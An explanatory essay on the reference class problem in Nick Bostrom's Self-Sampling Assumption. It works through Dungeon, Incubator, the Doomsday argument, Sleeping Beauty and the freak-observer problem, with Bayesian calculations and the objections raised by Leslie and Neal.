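# The observer reference class in Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption

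## How the Self-Sampling Assumption works and why it needs a reference class

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is a rule for weighing evidence about one's own place in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about the biases that arise because evidence only reaches observers who are in a position to have it. Under SSA, you should reason as though you were drawn at random from a certain group of observers, called your reference class. Bostrom did not specify who belongs to that class when he stated the rule, and you cannot calculate a probability with SSA until you decide. Many problems have the same answer under any sensible choice of class, but in others, including one about how long humanity will last, the answer can depend on the choice.

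SSA governs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone who thinks rain as likely as not has a credence of 1/2 in rain. The credences SSA governs depend on indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the distinction with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He knew all along that someone was making a mess, but only later realised that he was that shopper. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts.

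SSA links the two kinds of information. If h is a hypothesis about what the world contains and E is some property you might find yourself to have, then

P(I have E | h) = (members of the reference class with E, if h is true) / (all members of the reference class, if h is true).

This gives every member of the reference class equal weight, which is the usual choice, though Bostrom also left the weighting open. His motive came partly from cosmology. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made somewhere, if only by a freak observer whom a rare chance event has produced or deluded. An observation can therefore favour one theory over another through the share of observers who make it, but not through the bare fact that someone does. In *Anthropic Principles*, the chapter that introduces SSA, Bostrom presents it as methodological advice that requires no physical lottery assigning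 people to their places. He also called it preliminary, and later replaced it with a rule about observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's existence.

### Dungeon

The simplest case in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* is Dungeon. The world consists of a dungeon with one hundred cells and a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the outside of their own cells. Under SSA, a prisoner should have 90% credence that her cell is blue, because 90% of the prisoners are in blue cells. Most people Bostrom asked agreed.

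A first defence of the answer is that if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. That is not quite enough, because other approaches would win at least as many bets. A list giving the right colour for each prisoner would win all hundred, but nobody in the dungeon could tell it from the many wrong lists. Complete certainty in blue would also win ninety, but a prisoner who was certain would bet on blue at any odds, and by Bayes' theorem she could never come to believe that her cell was red, even after stepping outside to look.

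A better defence is based on betting. Suppose that every prisoner has the same credence p that her cell is blue, and will buy or sell for p a ticket that pays 1 if it is. A bookmaker who sells one ticket to each prisoner collects 100p and pays out 90, so the prisoners are certain to lose money as a group if p is above 0.9. If p is below 0.9, the bookmaker can buy the tickets from them instead, and they lose again. They avoid a guaranteed loss only if p is exactly 0.9.

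Two cases by the philosopher John Leslie support a wider reference class. In Emeralds, three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and no idea which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, so the class can include people from different times. In Two Batches, a plan produces three humans of one sex and, centuries later, five thousand of the other. You know you are female but not which sex got the large batch. Leslie answers that it was almost certainly the female one, since if everyone bet that their own sex got the large batch, five thousand people would win and three would lose. If he is right, the reference class must include both sexes. A woman whose class contained only women could not reach his answer, because she would be sure to find herself female whichever batch was large.

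The example so far works without specifying exactly where the reference class ends. To see why, suppose ten of the blue cells hold polar bears instead of prisoners. If the bears belong to the reference class, the prisoner starts with a 90/100 probability of being in a blue cell. She then notes that she is not a bear, rules out the ten blue cells that hold bears, and arrives at 80/90. If the bears do not belong, 80 of the 90 members are in blue cells from the start. She gets about 89% either way.

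When you add creatures that you know you are not to the reference class, you divide the probability of your evidence by some factor. If that factor is the same on every hypothesis, it cancels in Bayes' theorem. This usually happens when all the hypotheses imply the same number of observers, but not always. In Two Batches, 5,003 people exist on either hypothesis, but the number of men varies, so leaving the men out of the class changes the answer.

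### Incubator

In Incubator, the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. A mindless machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. Either way, the machine creates a man with a black beard in Room 1. If and only if the coin lands heads, it also creates something else, x, in Room 2. You find yourself in one of the rooms and learn that it is Room 1. What should your credence in heads be?

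Let x be a man with a white beard. The coin is fair, so P(Heads) = P(Tails) = 1/2. On tails the only observer is in Room 1, and P(Room 1 | Tails) = 1. On heads there are two observers, one in each room, and SSA gives P(Room 1 | Heads) = 1/2. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Heads | Room 1) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

Now let x be a rock. Rocks are not observers, so on heads as on tails the man in Room 1 is the only member of the reference class, and P(Room 1 | Heads) = 1. Then

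P(Heads | Room 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Bostrom argues that your credence in heads should not be 1/2 in both cases, even though the coin is fair, because a known chance fixes your credence only when you have no further relevant information, and here you do. Suppose the rooms are dark and you are about to see your beard in a mirror. A white beard would prove that the coin fell heads. Since that finding would raise your credence in heads, the other possible finding must lower it if your credences are to be coherent. This argument shows which way your credence should change, but you need SSA to calculate by how much.

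The result also depends on having a credence of 1/2 before you look. That credence would change under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the principle that your existence favours hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things equal. Bostrom sets SIA aside for these calculations. Including it would return the answer for the two men to 1/2.

Bostrom excludes rocks from the reference class because the arguments for SSA do not apply to them. A rock cannot bet or hold a false belief, so including rocks does not improve anyone's record of bets or beliefs. It also seems impossible to imagine being unsure whether you are the man in Room 1 or the rock in Room 2. Bostrom (1996) had already made a similar point about trees in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. We should not draw conclusions about the number of oaks from being early members of the class of oaks-or-humans,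 because none of us could have turned out to be an oak.

What you should believe about the coin therefore depends on what would be in Room 2, even though you know that you are in Room 1. With a gifted chimpanzee there, the answer is 1/3 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they do not. Bostrom names four kinds of borderline case. The first is beings with limited intellect, such as chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with brain damage or anyone else who cannot follow the probabilistic reasoning that SSA involves. The second is people who know nothing about the experimental set-up. The third is people who have both the ability and the information but never think of applying SSA. The fourth is exotic minds, such as angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans, the much-altered descendants that humans may one day have.

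Bostrom does not claim that a creature can fall outside the class in all four ways, and he allows that perhaps no intellect is too clever to belong. His own tests leave hard cases unsettled, such as whether someone with a severe mental disability can bet, or whether you could have turned out to be that person. Someone designing a thought experiment can stipulate that no borderline creatures exist, and Bostrom expected many real applications to be close enough to that ideal that the vagueness would do no harm.

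### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is a real application where the vagueness may do a good deal of harm. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and Leslie was the first to state it clearly in print. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with a variant of Incubator that has a hundred numbered cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one person appears in each cubicle, and if it lands tails, one person appears in each of cubicles 1 to 10 only. You find yourself in cubicle 7. Being there is ten times as probable on tails (1/10) as on heads (1/100), so your credence in tails should rise from 50% to about 91%.

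Now replace the cubicle numbers with birth ranks, the positions of people in the order of all human births. In *The Doomsday Argument* Bostrom compares two hypotheses:

- H1: there will have been 200 billion humans in total.
- H2: there will have been 200 trillion humans in total.

Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and other dangers gives H1 a prior probability of 5% and H2 the remaining 95%. Your birth rank, R, is about 60 billion, which is possible on either hypothesis. If the reference class is all humans, SSA gives P(R | H1) = 1/(200 billion) and P(R | H2) = 1/(200 trillion). The first is a thousand times the second, so

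P(H1 | R) = (0.05 × 1000) / (0.05 × 1000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98.

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5% to about 98%. A different prior would change the final figure, but the shift always favours hypotheses with fewer humans.

Bostrom did not think that Incubator alone compels anyone to accept this. A man in Incubator can easily imagine not knowing the colour of his beard and ask what he would then have believed. To defend the Doomsday argument in the same way, one needs a situation in which you have all your present evidence about humanity's prospects but do not know your birth rank. Bostrom tried one in which you do not know how many alien species came before ours, and found that it fails because you would still know your rank among humans. He called this a loose end that a sceptic may cling to, and said he thought the Doomsday argument ultimately failed.

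The reference class determines both denominators. We should divide by 200 trillion only if all 200 trillion people belong to the class. Suppose that on H2 the first 200 billion are humans like us and the rest are posthumans. If posthumans do not belong, the class has 200 billion members on both hypotheses, so your birth rank favours neither and the probability of H1 stays at 5%. Bostrom concludes that if posthumans are outside the class, the argument could show at most that the change to posthumans will probably come before vastly more humans have lived.

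Widening the class can have a similar effect. Suppose your reference class includes 10<sup>18</sup> alien observers who exist whatever happens to humanity. The denominators become 10<sup>18</sup> plus 200 billion and 10<sup>18</sup> plus 200 trillion, which are almost equal, so the probability of H1 again stays at about 5%. Being an early human is still evidence for H1, but being human at all is now evidence for H2, and the two effects cancel.

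### Leslie's proposal

Leslie knew of the problem but suggested that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He argued that the next few centuries would have large populations if no disaster came, and that machines were unlikely in that time to acquire thought processes that would lead people to call them human. Bostrom replied that many who had studied the question expected such machines before 2050. He added that a vague reference class might also be a sign that something was wrong with the argument.

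Leslie's fuller answer was that you may choose the reference class to suit your question. If an urn holds balls of many shades and you want to know how many are red, you decide which shades count as red, classify the ball you draw and apply Bayes' theorem. Someone interested in everything from faint pink to dark purple draws the boundary elsewhere, and neither of you is mistaken. Leslie thought you could likewise count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if you care about their future, and leave them out if you don't.

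This freedom seems to allow absurd classes, such as everyone born on the same day as you or later. You are among the very first members of that class, so the calculation predicts that humanity will end soon. Leslie accepted the class and proposed adjusting the prior probabilities to match, a remedy he credited to Carter. The prior probability that humanity would end in the week of your birth was tiny, and Leslie held that such a small prior prevents any inappropriately frightening result.

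Bostrom's refutation uses a different reference class, people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that such people will die out exactly when humanity does, and on ordinary evidence you assign a 25% probability to this happening before 2100. You can run the Doomsday calculation from this prior using either all humans or only those who know about Crick and Watson as the reference class. The two classes give different probabilities that humanity will die out before 2100.

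Bostrom gives no further figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose early extinction means 70 billion humans in total, of whom 2 billion know about Crick and Watson, and late extinction means 700 billion, of whom 200 billion know. If the reference class is all humans, your position is ten times as probable under early extinction as under late extinction, which raises the probability of early extinction from 25% to about 77%. If the class is only those who know, your position is a hundred times as probable, and the 25% rises to about 97%. To reach 77% with the narrower class, you would need a prior of about 3%. But your evidence about the dangers facing humanity supports 25%, and that evidence does not change when you redraw the class. As Bostrom argued in 1996, a prior can compensate for at most one choice of class, and numbers chosen to produce a desired result no longer represent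 anyone's prior beliefs.

His remedy in that paper was to avoid classes that people define by reference to themselves. He compared the case to a washing machine that will stop at an unknown time within the hour. A computer reads the machine's hidden timer and calls you to look at a random moment of its run. If the call comes after two minutes and five seconds, you have good evidence that the run is short, but no evidence that it will end within the next thirty seconds. The call did come very early in the interval that began at minute two, but you made up that interval yourself, and the computer picked its moment from the whole run.

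Leslie's freedom to choose a reference class sometimes looks harmless. A haemophiliac who wants to know how many haemophiliacs there will ever have been might reason from her position among haemophiliacs, and this does not seem worse than the original argument. Bostrom explains this by saying that we tacitly assume haemophiliacs are a roughly constant fraction of humanity. If gene therapy may instead eliminate the condition long before humans die out, a haemophiliac seems to have no special reason to expect the therapy to succeed, even though success would make her position among haemophiliacs less unusual.

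The same assumption limits a recent attempt to show that the choice of class is unimportant. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) combine the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists with the probability that a random draw from the reference class would pick that person. They apply this method to the Doomsday argument, first with *Homo sapiens* as the class and then with the whole genus *Homo*. The results differ by a factor that depends only on f, the fraction of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*. They treat this factor as a constant when estimating the total size of *Homo*, and conclude that the class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as it is large enough for the question.

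That works if f is independent of the total. It fails in the aliens example, where humans' share of all observers is a thousand times as large on H2 as on H1. As a result, the wider class gives 5% and the narrower one 98%. Brewer and colleagues say that such quantities usually depend on each other in applications of their method, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

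## Observer-moments and reference classes that change with what one knows

Bostrom thought that arguments like the Doomsday argument led to conclusions strange enough to justify going beyond SSA, and he moved from observers to observer-moments largely to avoid those conclusions.

### Adam and Eve

Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people in the world. They know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise nobody will come after them. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve does not conceive, there will only ever be two humans, so Adam and Eve are certain to be among the first two. If she does conceive and there are more than two billion humans in the end, fewer than one human in a billion is among the first two. With a prior probability of 1/2 for pregnancy, SSA gives

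P(child | I am among the first two) < (10<sup>-9</sup> × 1/2) / (10<sup>-9</sup> × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) ≈ 10<sup>-9</sup>.

Eve may know a great deal about human reproduction, and Bostrom even lets her have statistics from a large population of lobotomised humans, who are outside her reference class. The prior of 1/2 already reflects all of this knowledge, and the probability still falls to about one in a billion.

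In a second version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child, and they firmly intend to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior probability of such a deer is one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, billions of people will follow, and Adam's chance of being among the first two is about one in a billion. The odds are therefore about 100,000 to 1 that a deer will come, so Adam doesn't need to hunt.

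Bostrom denied that this gives Adam psychic powers. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. If a couple in our own past had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have turned up, and Adam would have been reasonable but mistaken. Leslie objected to the serpent's argument because he held that SSA works smoothly only when the relevant part of the future is as good as determined. Bostrom disagreed, and added that one can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply in a deterministic world. But he could not explain away the fact that SSA, with everyone in the reference class, makes it rational for Adam to expect the deer.

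### From observers to observer-moments

SSA deals with uncertainty about which observer you are, but you can also be uncertain about which part of your life you are in. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom covers both kinds of uncertainty with the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), under which you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

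Bostrom's first example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at any time his credence that he is there should be 2/3. The result is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments are equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring their length by the amount of experience they contain, though his argument does not depend on this.

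He then adds a timetable to the version of Incubator in which heads produces a white-bearded man as well as the black-bearded one. Each man spends an hour in the dark, unable to see his beard, and then an hour in the light with a mirror. If we count one observer-moment per man per hour, there are four moments on heads and two on tails.

Suppose that all these moments belong to one reference class, and that the light has come on to show you a black beard. One moment in four is like yours on heads, and one in two on tails. Your credence in heads should be

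(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The Doomsday argument and the serpent's advice both depend on this shift towards fewer observers. Suppose instead that the moments in the dark, the moments of seeing a black beard, and the moments of seeing a white beard form three separate classes. If you see a black beard, so does everyone in your class, whichever way the coin fell. Your evidence then has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

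The man with the white beard knows that the coin fell heads, because he would not exist otherwise. (The online version of the chapter mistakenly gives the white beard as proof of tails in one sentence and mentions a black beard in the formulas for this man.) In the dark, both men have a credence of 1/2 in heads under either arrangement, because half of all moments are dark whether the coin fell heads or tails.

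Bostrom argues that these divisions are not arbitrary. A man who has seen his beard no longer wonders about its colour, and what he has learned bears on how the coin landed. Similar divisions would help in Eve's case. If her reference class contains only moments at which people are wondering whether the first couple will have a child, it leaves out her possible descendants, who would know the answer. The class then has the same members whether or not she becomes pregnant, so the probability of pregnancy stays at 1/2.

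### Why the later moment need not follow the earlier one

An obvious objection is that Bayesian reasoners normally update by conditionalization, which means that when they learn something, they adopt the credence they already had on the supposition that it was true. While the man is still in the dark, his credence in heads on the supposition that his beard is black is 1/3, as in the original Incubator, under either arrangement of classes. So it seems that he should move to 1/3 when the light comes on.

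Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it, because he can no longer truly think "this moment is in the first hour", as he could in the dark. The thought "this observer-moment has a black beard" also means something different now, because "this" refers to a different moment. If the reference class depends on which moment you are, losing "this moment is in the first hour" can change the probabilities you should use. The credence of 1/3 was right for a moment in the dark, but it need not be right for a later moment.

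The reply shows that separate classes are possible, but Bostrom says it does not prove that the later moment must use a different class. Anyone willing to accept the results about Adam and Eve, he says, may keep the universal reference class (ℜU), which contains all observer-moments. For someone who rejects those results, he argues that separate classes are the coherent option.

### The Observation Equation

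Bostrom's general formula, the Observation Equation, gives the credence that an observer-moment should have once it has a reference class. It covers possible moments as well as actual ones. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w<sub>σ</sub>) / |Ω<sub>σ</sub> ∩ Ω(w<sub>σ</sub>)|, summed over every σ in Ω<sub>h</sub> ∩ Ω<sub>e</sub>,

γ = Σ P(w<sub>σ</sub>) / |Ω<sub>σ</sub> ∩ Ω(w<sub>σ</sub>)|, summed over every σ in Ω<sub>e</sub>.

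Here σ is a possible observer-moment and w<sub>σ</sub> is the possible world it belongs to. Ω<sub>e</sub> is the set of possible moments for which the evidence is true, and Ω<sub>h</sub> is the set for which the hypothesis is true. Ω<sub>σ</sub> is the reference class of σ, and Ω(w<sub>σ</sub>) is the set of all moments in w<sub>σ</sub>. Vertical bars around a set denote its number of members.

In words, the probability of h given your evidence is the total weight of the possible moments that have your evidence and for which h is true, divided by the total weight of all possible moments that have your evidence. A moment's weight is the prior probability of its world divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) points out that this is the ordinary formula for conditional probability if one reads each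 weight as the prior probability of being that moment.

In Incubator, two possible moments have the evidence "I see that my beard is black", one on heads and one on tails. With separate classes, each moment has a weight of 1/2, so γ is 1 and the credence in heads is 1/2, the values that *Anthropic Bias* gives. With a single class, the weights are 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 on tails, so the credence in heads is 1/3. The equation works equally well with either choice.

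### Sleeping Beauty

*Observation Selection Theory Applied* uses the equation on a much-debated puzzle about memory loss. On Sunday, Beauty learns what will happen to her. She will wake on Monday without knowing the day, hear in the afternoon that it is Monday, and go back to sleep. Experimenters will then toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they will erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes without knowing the day?

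Adam Elga answered 1/3, arguing that if the experiment ran many times, only a third of Beauty's awakenings would follow heads. David Lewis answered 1/2 because he thought Beauty always knew she would wake at least once and so learns nothing relevant when she does. Bostrom held that the answer depends on which other observer-moments exist and which of them are in Beauty's reference class.

Suppose first that Beauty is the only observer in the world. On heads she is awake for three periods, each counted as one moment: Sunday, Monday before she knows the day, and Monday after she knows. On tails she also has Tuesday, which makes four. The minimal reference class (ℜ0) contains only the moments that she cannot tell apart from her present one. When she wakes without knowing the day, there is one such moment on heads, weighted 1/2, and there are two on tails, each weighted 1/4. Heads and tails therefore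 have equal total weight, so her credence in heads is 1/2.

If her class contains all seven possible moments, the single uninformed moment on heads has a weight of 1/2 ÷ 3 = 1/6. The two on tails have a weight of 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 each, or 1/4 together. Her credence in heads is then

(1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 2/5.

There may also be N moments that belong to other people and exist whichever way the coin lands. If her reference class includes them, one of its N + 3 moments has her evidence when the coin lands heads, and two of its N + 4 moments do when it lands tails. Her credence in heads is then about 0.335 when N is 100, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows. If her class excludes these moments, they don't affect her credence.

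The equation also gives her credence after she hears that it is Monday:

| Beauty's reference class | Credence in heads on waking | After she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Only moments she cannot tell apart from her present one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All seven of her possible moments | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| Her moments and very many outsiders | about 1/3 | about 1/2 |

Bostrom saw this as a way to accommodate both sides of the Sleeping Beauty debate. If the experiment is run many times, the awakenings in the other runs count as outsiders, and Beauty's credence in heads should be near 1/3. If it is run once and nobody else is in her reference class, her credence should be 1/2.

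### The hybrid model

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, as in the first row of the table. He called this the hybrid model because it agrees with Lewis about the first credence and with Elga about the second. Lewis thought the news should raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. He assigned an uninformed Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday, so when she rules out Tuesday, heads becomes twice as probable as tails.

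Bostrom tested both rivals with an extreme case in which tails leads to a million extra awakenings. On Elga's reasoning, Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes should be 1 in 1,000,002. On Lewis's reasoning, her credence is 1/2 when she wakes, but she becomes almost certain of heads once she learns that it is Monday, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet.

Bostrom used a bet to illustrate the problem with Lewis's view. On Monday, Beauty can win $1,000 if ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads, but will lose $100,000 if any lands tails. If she loses, a million days of awakenings with memory loss will follow. The prior probability of ten heads is less than one in a thousand. By Lewis's reasoning, Beauty should raise it to 99.8% when she learns that this is the first awakening, which gives the bet an expected value of $798. Bostrom thought she would be crazy to take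 it.

The hybrid model escapes both results, but it seems to break the rule of conditionalization. The blog post *sleeping beauty should remain pure* makes this complaint using the extreme case, in which Beauty has ruled out 99.9999% of the situations she might have been in on tails, yet her credence in tails does not change. Bostrom replies much as he did for Incubator. When Beauty is uninformed, "it is Monday" means that she is at an uninformed moment on Monday. After she hears the news, she is at a different, informed moment. While uninformed, she was certain that she was not at an informed moment, so she had no credence in heads conditional on being at one. In Bostrom's view, she therefore does not violate conditionalization.

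A bookmaker can still take advantage of her. He goes through the experiment with Beauty, loses his memory when she does, and offers two bets:

- Whenever they wake without knowing the day, Beauty gets $10 if it is Monday and the coin lands heads, and pays $20 if it is Monday and the coin lands tails. On Tuesday no money changes hands.
- When they know that it is Monday, she gets $15 if the coin lands tails and pays $15 if it lands heads.

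Both bets look fair by her credences at the time, but together they cost her $5 whichever way the coin lands. Bostrom answers that she should refuse the first bet. On tails she would face it twice, and when the number of bets depends on the outcome, fair betting odds can differ from a person's credence. She may also turn down bets because she knows that her memory may be erased and wants to limit the damage. He admits that no money changes hands on the Tuesday bet, but holds that it matters because the bookmaker cannot offer the bet on Monday alone. He calls his defence of the model tentative.

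The defence is weaker in Incubator, where nobody loses his memory. A bookmaker can offer the first bet to every man in the dark, with "my beard is black" in place of "it is Monday" and with heads and tails exchanged. He then offers a bet on heads at even odds to any man who sees that his own beard is black. A man who has a credence of 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 in the light will think both bets fair, and will lose $5 if his beard is black. A third bet, which pays him $1 if his beard is black and costs him $3 if it is white, also looks fair in the dark and ensures that every man loses. Each man makes each bet at most once and remembers doing so. Bostrom could still say that the man in the light is at a new moment with a new class, but he would have to explain why a man should plan to accept bets that together guarantee him a loss.

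### Beauty and the Prince

Later in 2006, after Bostrom's article on the hybrid model had appeared online, the statistician Radford Neal objected to the narrow classes themselves in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Neal's test is to add a companion with the same information and see whether the two agree. Beauty's companion is a Prince who sleeps in the same room. He wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and he too forgets Monday. Both know the arrangements.

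When the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3. She is awake on one of his two days if the coin lands heads and on both if it lands tails, so he is twice as likely to see her awake on tails. Beauty can follow this reasoning and has no further information about the experiment. Yet if her reference class contains only her own uninformed awakenings, her credence is 1/2. Neal sees no reason why she should reject for herself an argument that she accepts for him. She could work out the argument even if he were behind a curtain, and Neal asks whether it would matter if he were not there at all.

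The two agree if they share a class. Let it contain every awakening of either person before Wednesday. On heads there are three, one of them Beauty's, and on tails there are four, two of them hers. Her credence in heads is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5.

The Prince starts with a 4/7 probability of heads, because two of the three awakenings are his on heads and two of the four on tails. Seeing Beauty awake halves his odds on heads from 4:3 to 2:3, so his probability of heads is also 2/5. (Bostrom got 2/5 from a different class, made up of Beauty's own moments.) If the shared class contains all human awakenings, both end up close to 1/3. Neal proved more generally that companions who each count only their own kind will usually disagree when the theories they are comparing imply different numbers of each kind. He concluded that people who use SSA without SIA must include in their class everyone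 with whom they expect to agree. He also doubted the answer 2/5, because it changes with the number of companions.

The problem can arise without memory loss. In another of Neal's cases, a sailor has a lover in each of two ports and tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each woman, and on heads he has one child, with the woman whose port is listed first in a certain guidebook. You are his child and have not seen the guidebook. Your mother reasons that she was certain to have a child on tails and had an even chance on heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3. If your reference class contains only the sailor's children, your credence in heads is 1/2, because on either outcome half of the class, on average, comes from your port. It would be odd for you and your mother to keep disagreeing about whether you have a half-sibling.

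One of Bostrom's two possible answers is to let Beauty widen her class to include the Prince, since the Observation Equation allows it and he never said that she must always use the narrow one. This restores agreement, but it limits the answer of 1/2 to cases in which nobody else is in her class, and the equation does not determine how many other people she should count. In a world with billions of people, counting everyone brings her answer close to 1/3.

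Bostrom can also accept the disagreement and deny that Beauty and the Prince have the same information. He said this about Adam and the outside observer, who know the same facts about the world but differ over the deer because only Adam can think "I am among the first two humans". Likewise, only Beauty can think "I am Beauty". Neal's objection then depends on whether this thought can be evidence about the coin for Beauty but not for the Prince, who also knows that she is Beauty. Bostrom's theory allows that it can, and Neal regards the resulting disagreement as a sign that the theory has gone wrong. Neal also had a more specific complaint about the hybrid model. Bostrom had answered the argument from repeated experiments by supposing that Beauty forgets which run she is in, and Neal pointed out that one can just as well suppose that she remembers. If she knows that she is in the fortieth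 run, she can rule out that her current awakening belongs to any other run. With the narrow class, her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, even though only a third of her awakenings over the whole series will follow heads.

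## Which reference classes are allowed and how much is left to judgement

Neal objected to narrow reference classes because they make people with the same information disagree. Bostrom also thought a class could be too narrow, but his reason came from cosmology.

### The freak-observer problem

Suppose two theories, T1 and T2, both describe a universe with a huge number of observers. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins according to T1 and 3.1 according to T2. Astronomers measure 2.7, which ought to support T1. But in a large enough universe, someone will measure 2.7 even if T2 is true. A brain with false memories of the measurement might form by chance in a cloud of gas, or emerge in the radiation from a black hole. Neal adds that such extreme cases aren't needed, because ordinary experiments sometimes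 go wrong, and in a large universe somebody will get a misleading result for any quantity. "Someone measures 2.7" therefore has a probability of almost 1 on both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, Bostrom replaces this evidence with "we measure 2.7". On T1 almost everyone who measures properly gets 2.7, while on T2 only a tiny, mistaken minority do. If we reason as if we were chosen at random from all observers, our measurement is far more probable on T1.

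The minimal class, ℜ0, makes this reasoning impossible. It is so narrow that a moment with a pain in the toe and a moment with a pain in the finger belong to different classes. Everyone in an astronomer's minimal class has measured 2.7, whichever theory is true. The problem is general, as the Observation Equation shows. With ℜ0, the weights of all the moments in a world at which someone has your evidence add up to the world's prior probability, however many such moments there are. Your evidence can rule out theories on which nobody has it, but it cannot favour one theory over another if both guarantee that somebody does.

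*Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with a case called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Two theories are equally probable, and on both there are three rooms with one person in each. On T1, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. On T2, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Everyone knows the colour of their own beard but cannot see into the other rooms. You have a black beard.

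With ℜ0, the two blackbeards on T1 have a weight of 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 each, and the single blackbeard on T2 has a weight of 1/2. Your credence in T1 is therefore 1/2, as if your beard were no evidence at all. If the class contains everyone, each person has a weight of 1/2 ÷ 3 = 1/6, and your credence in T1 is

(2 × 1/6) / (2 × 1/6 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Bostrom held that 2/3 is correct, for the same reason that a measurement of 2.7 supports T1 in the cosmological case. He concluded that no workable reference class could be as narrow as ℜ0, though he found ℜ0 tempting because it is exact and avoids the strange results about Adam and Eve.

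The class does not have to be much wider. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom introduces ℜe, which adds only moments that differ very slightly from your own. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that your class contains everyone who measures 2.6, 2.7 or 2.8. If T1 is true, measurements cluster around the true value, and perhaps 98% of the class get 2.7. If T2 is true, these measurements come mostly from freak observers, whose errors are random, so only about a third of the class get 2.7. Measuring 2.7 therefore favours T1 by nearly three to one, even though the class excludes everyone who measures 3.1. Bostrom expected the real effect to be much stronger, because freak observers' other experiences would also vary at random.

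### The limits and their strength

Bostrom ended with four limits on the class:

- It must be wider than ℜ0.
- It must be at least as wide as ℜe.
- It must not be arbitrary, which means that irrelevant differences between two moments are no reason to put them in different classes.
- It should be narrower than the universal class, ℜU, though he called this limit less firm.

Anyone who rejects the first two limits can no longer test theories of a very large universe. The third is harder to apply, because Bostrom did not define a relevant difference and thought that an exact definition might be impossible. The fourth applies only to people who reject the conclusions that Adam and Eve reach by using SSA, and Leslie was willing to accept them. Neal's argument from companions has the opposite effect, since it requires a class that includes everyone with whom you would expect to agree. Neal granted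 that this requirement would make the choice of class less arbitrary.

Many classes lie between ℜe and ℜU. Bostrom thought further arguments might exclude some of them, perhaps all but one, though he suspected that "there will remain a subjective factor in the choice of reference class". He compared this to choosing a prior, the set of credences a Bayesian has before considering the evidence. Many Bayesians believe that some priors are unreasonable but that reasonable people could have different ones even after unlimited reflection. Bostrom saw no reason why people should have this freedom in their beliefs about what the world contains but none in their beliefs about their own place in it.

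Whether the choice of class is subjective is a separate question from whether the class changes from moment to moment. Each observer-moment might have exactly one correct class, but a different one for a man in the dark than for a man who has seen his beard. The class would then vary without leaving anything to personal judgement. Or everyone might be obliged to use ℜU at all times, with no fact to settle what counts as an observer-moment. The class would then never vary, but people would have to use judgement to draw its boundary.

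### Robustness as a test of rigour

If reasonable people can use different reference classes, an argument that works with all of those classes should convince everyone. Bostrom made this a test of scientific rigour, counting an argument as stronger when it makes fewer assumptions about the reference class. He pointed out that ordinary science depends on priors in a similar way. Someone with a peculiar enough prior could look at all our evidence and still doubt that the Moon is smaller than the Earth, but no reasonable person has such a prior.

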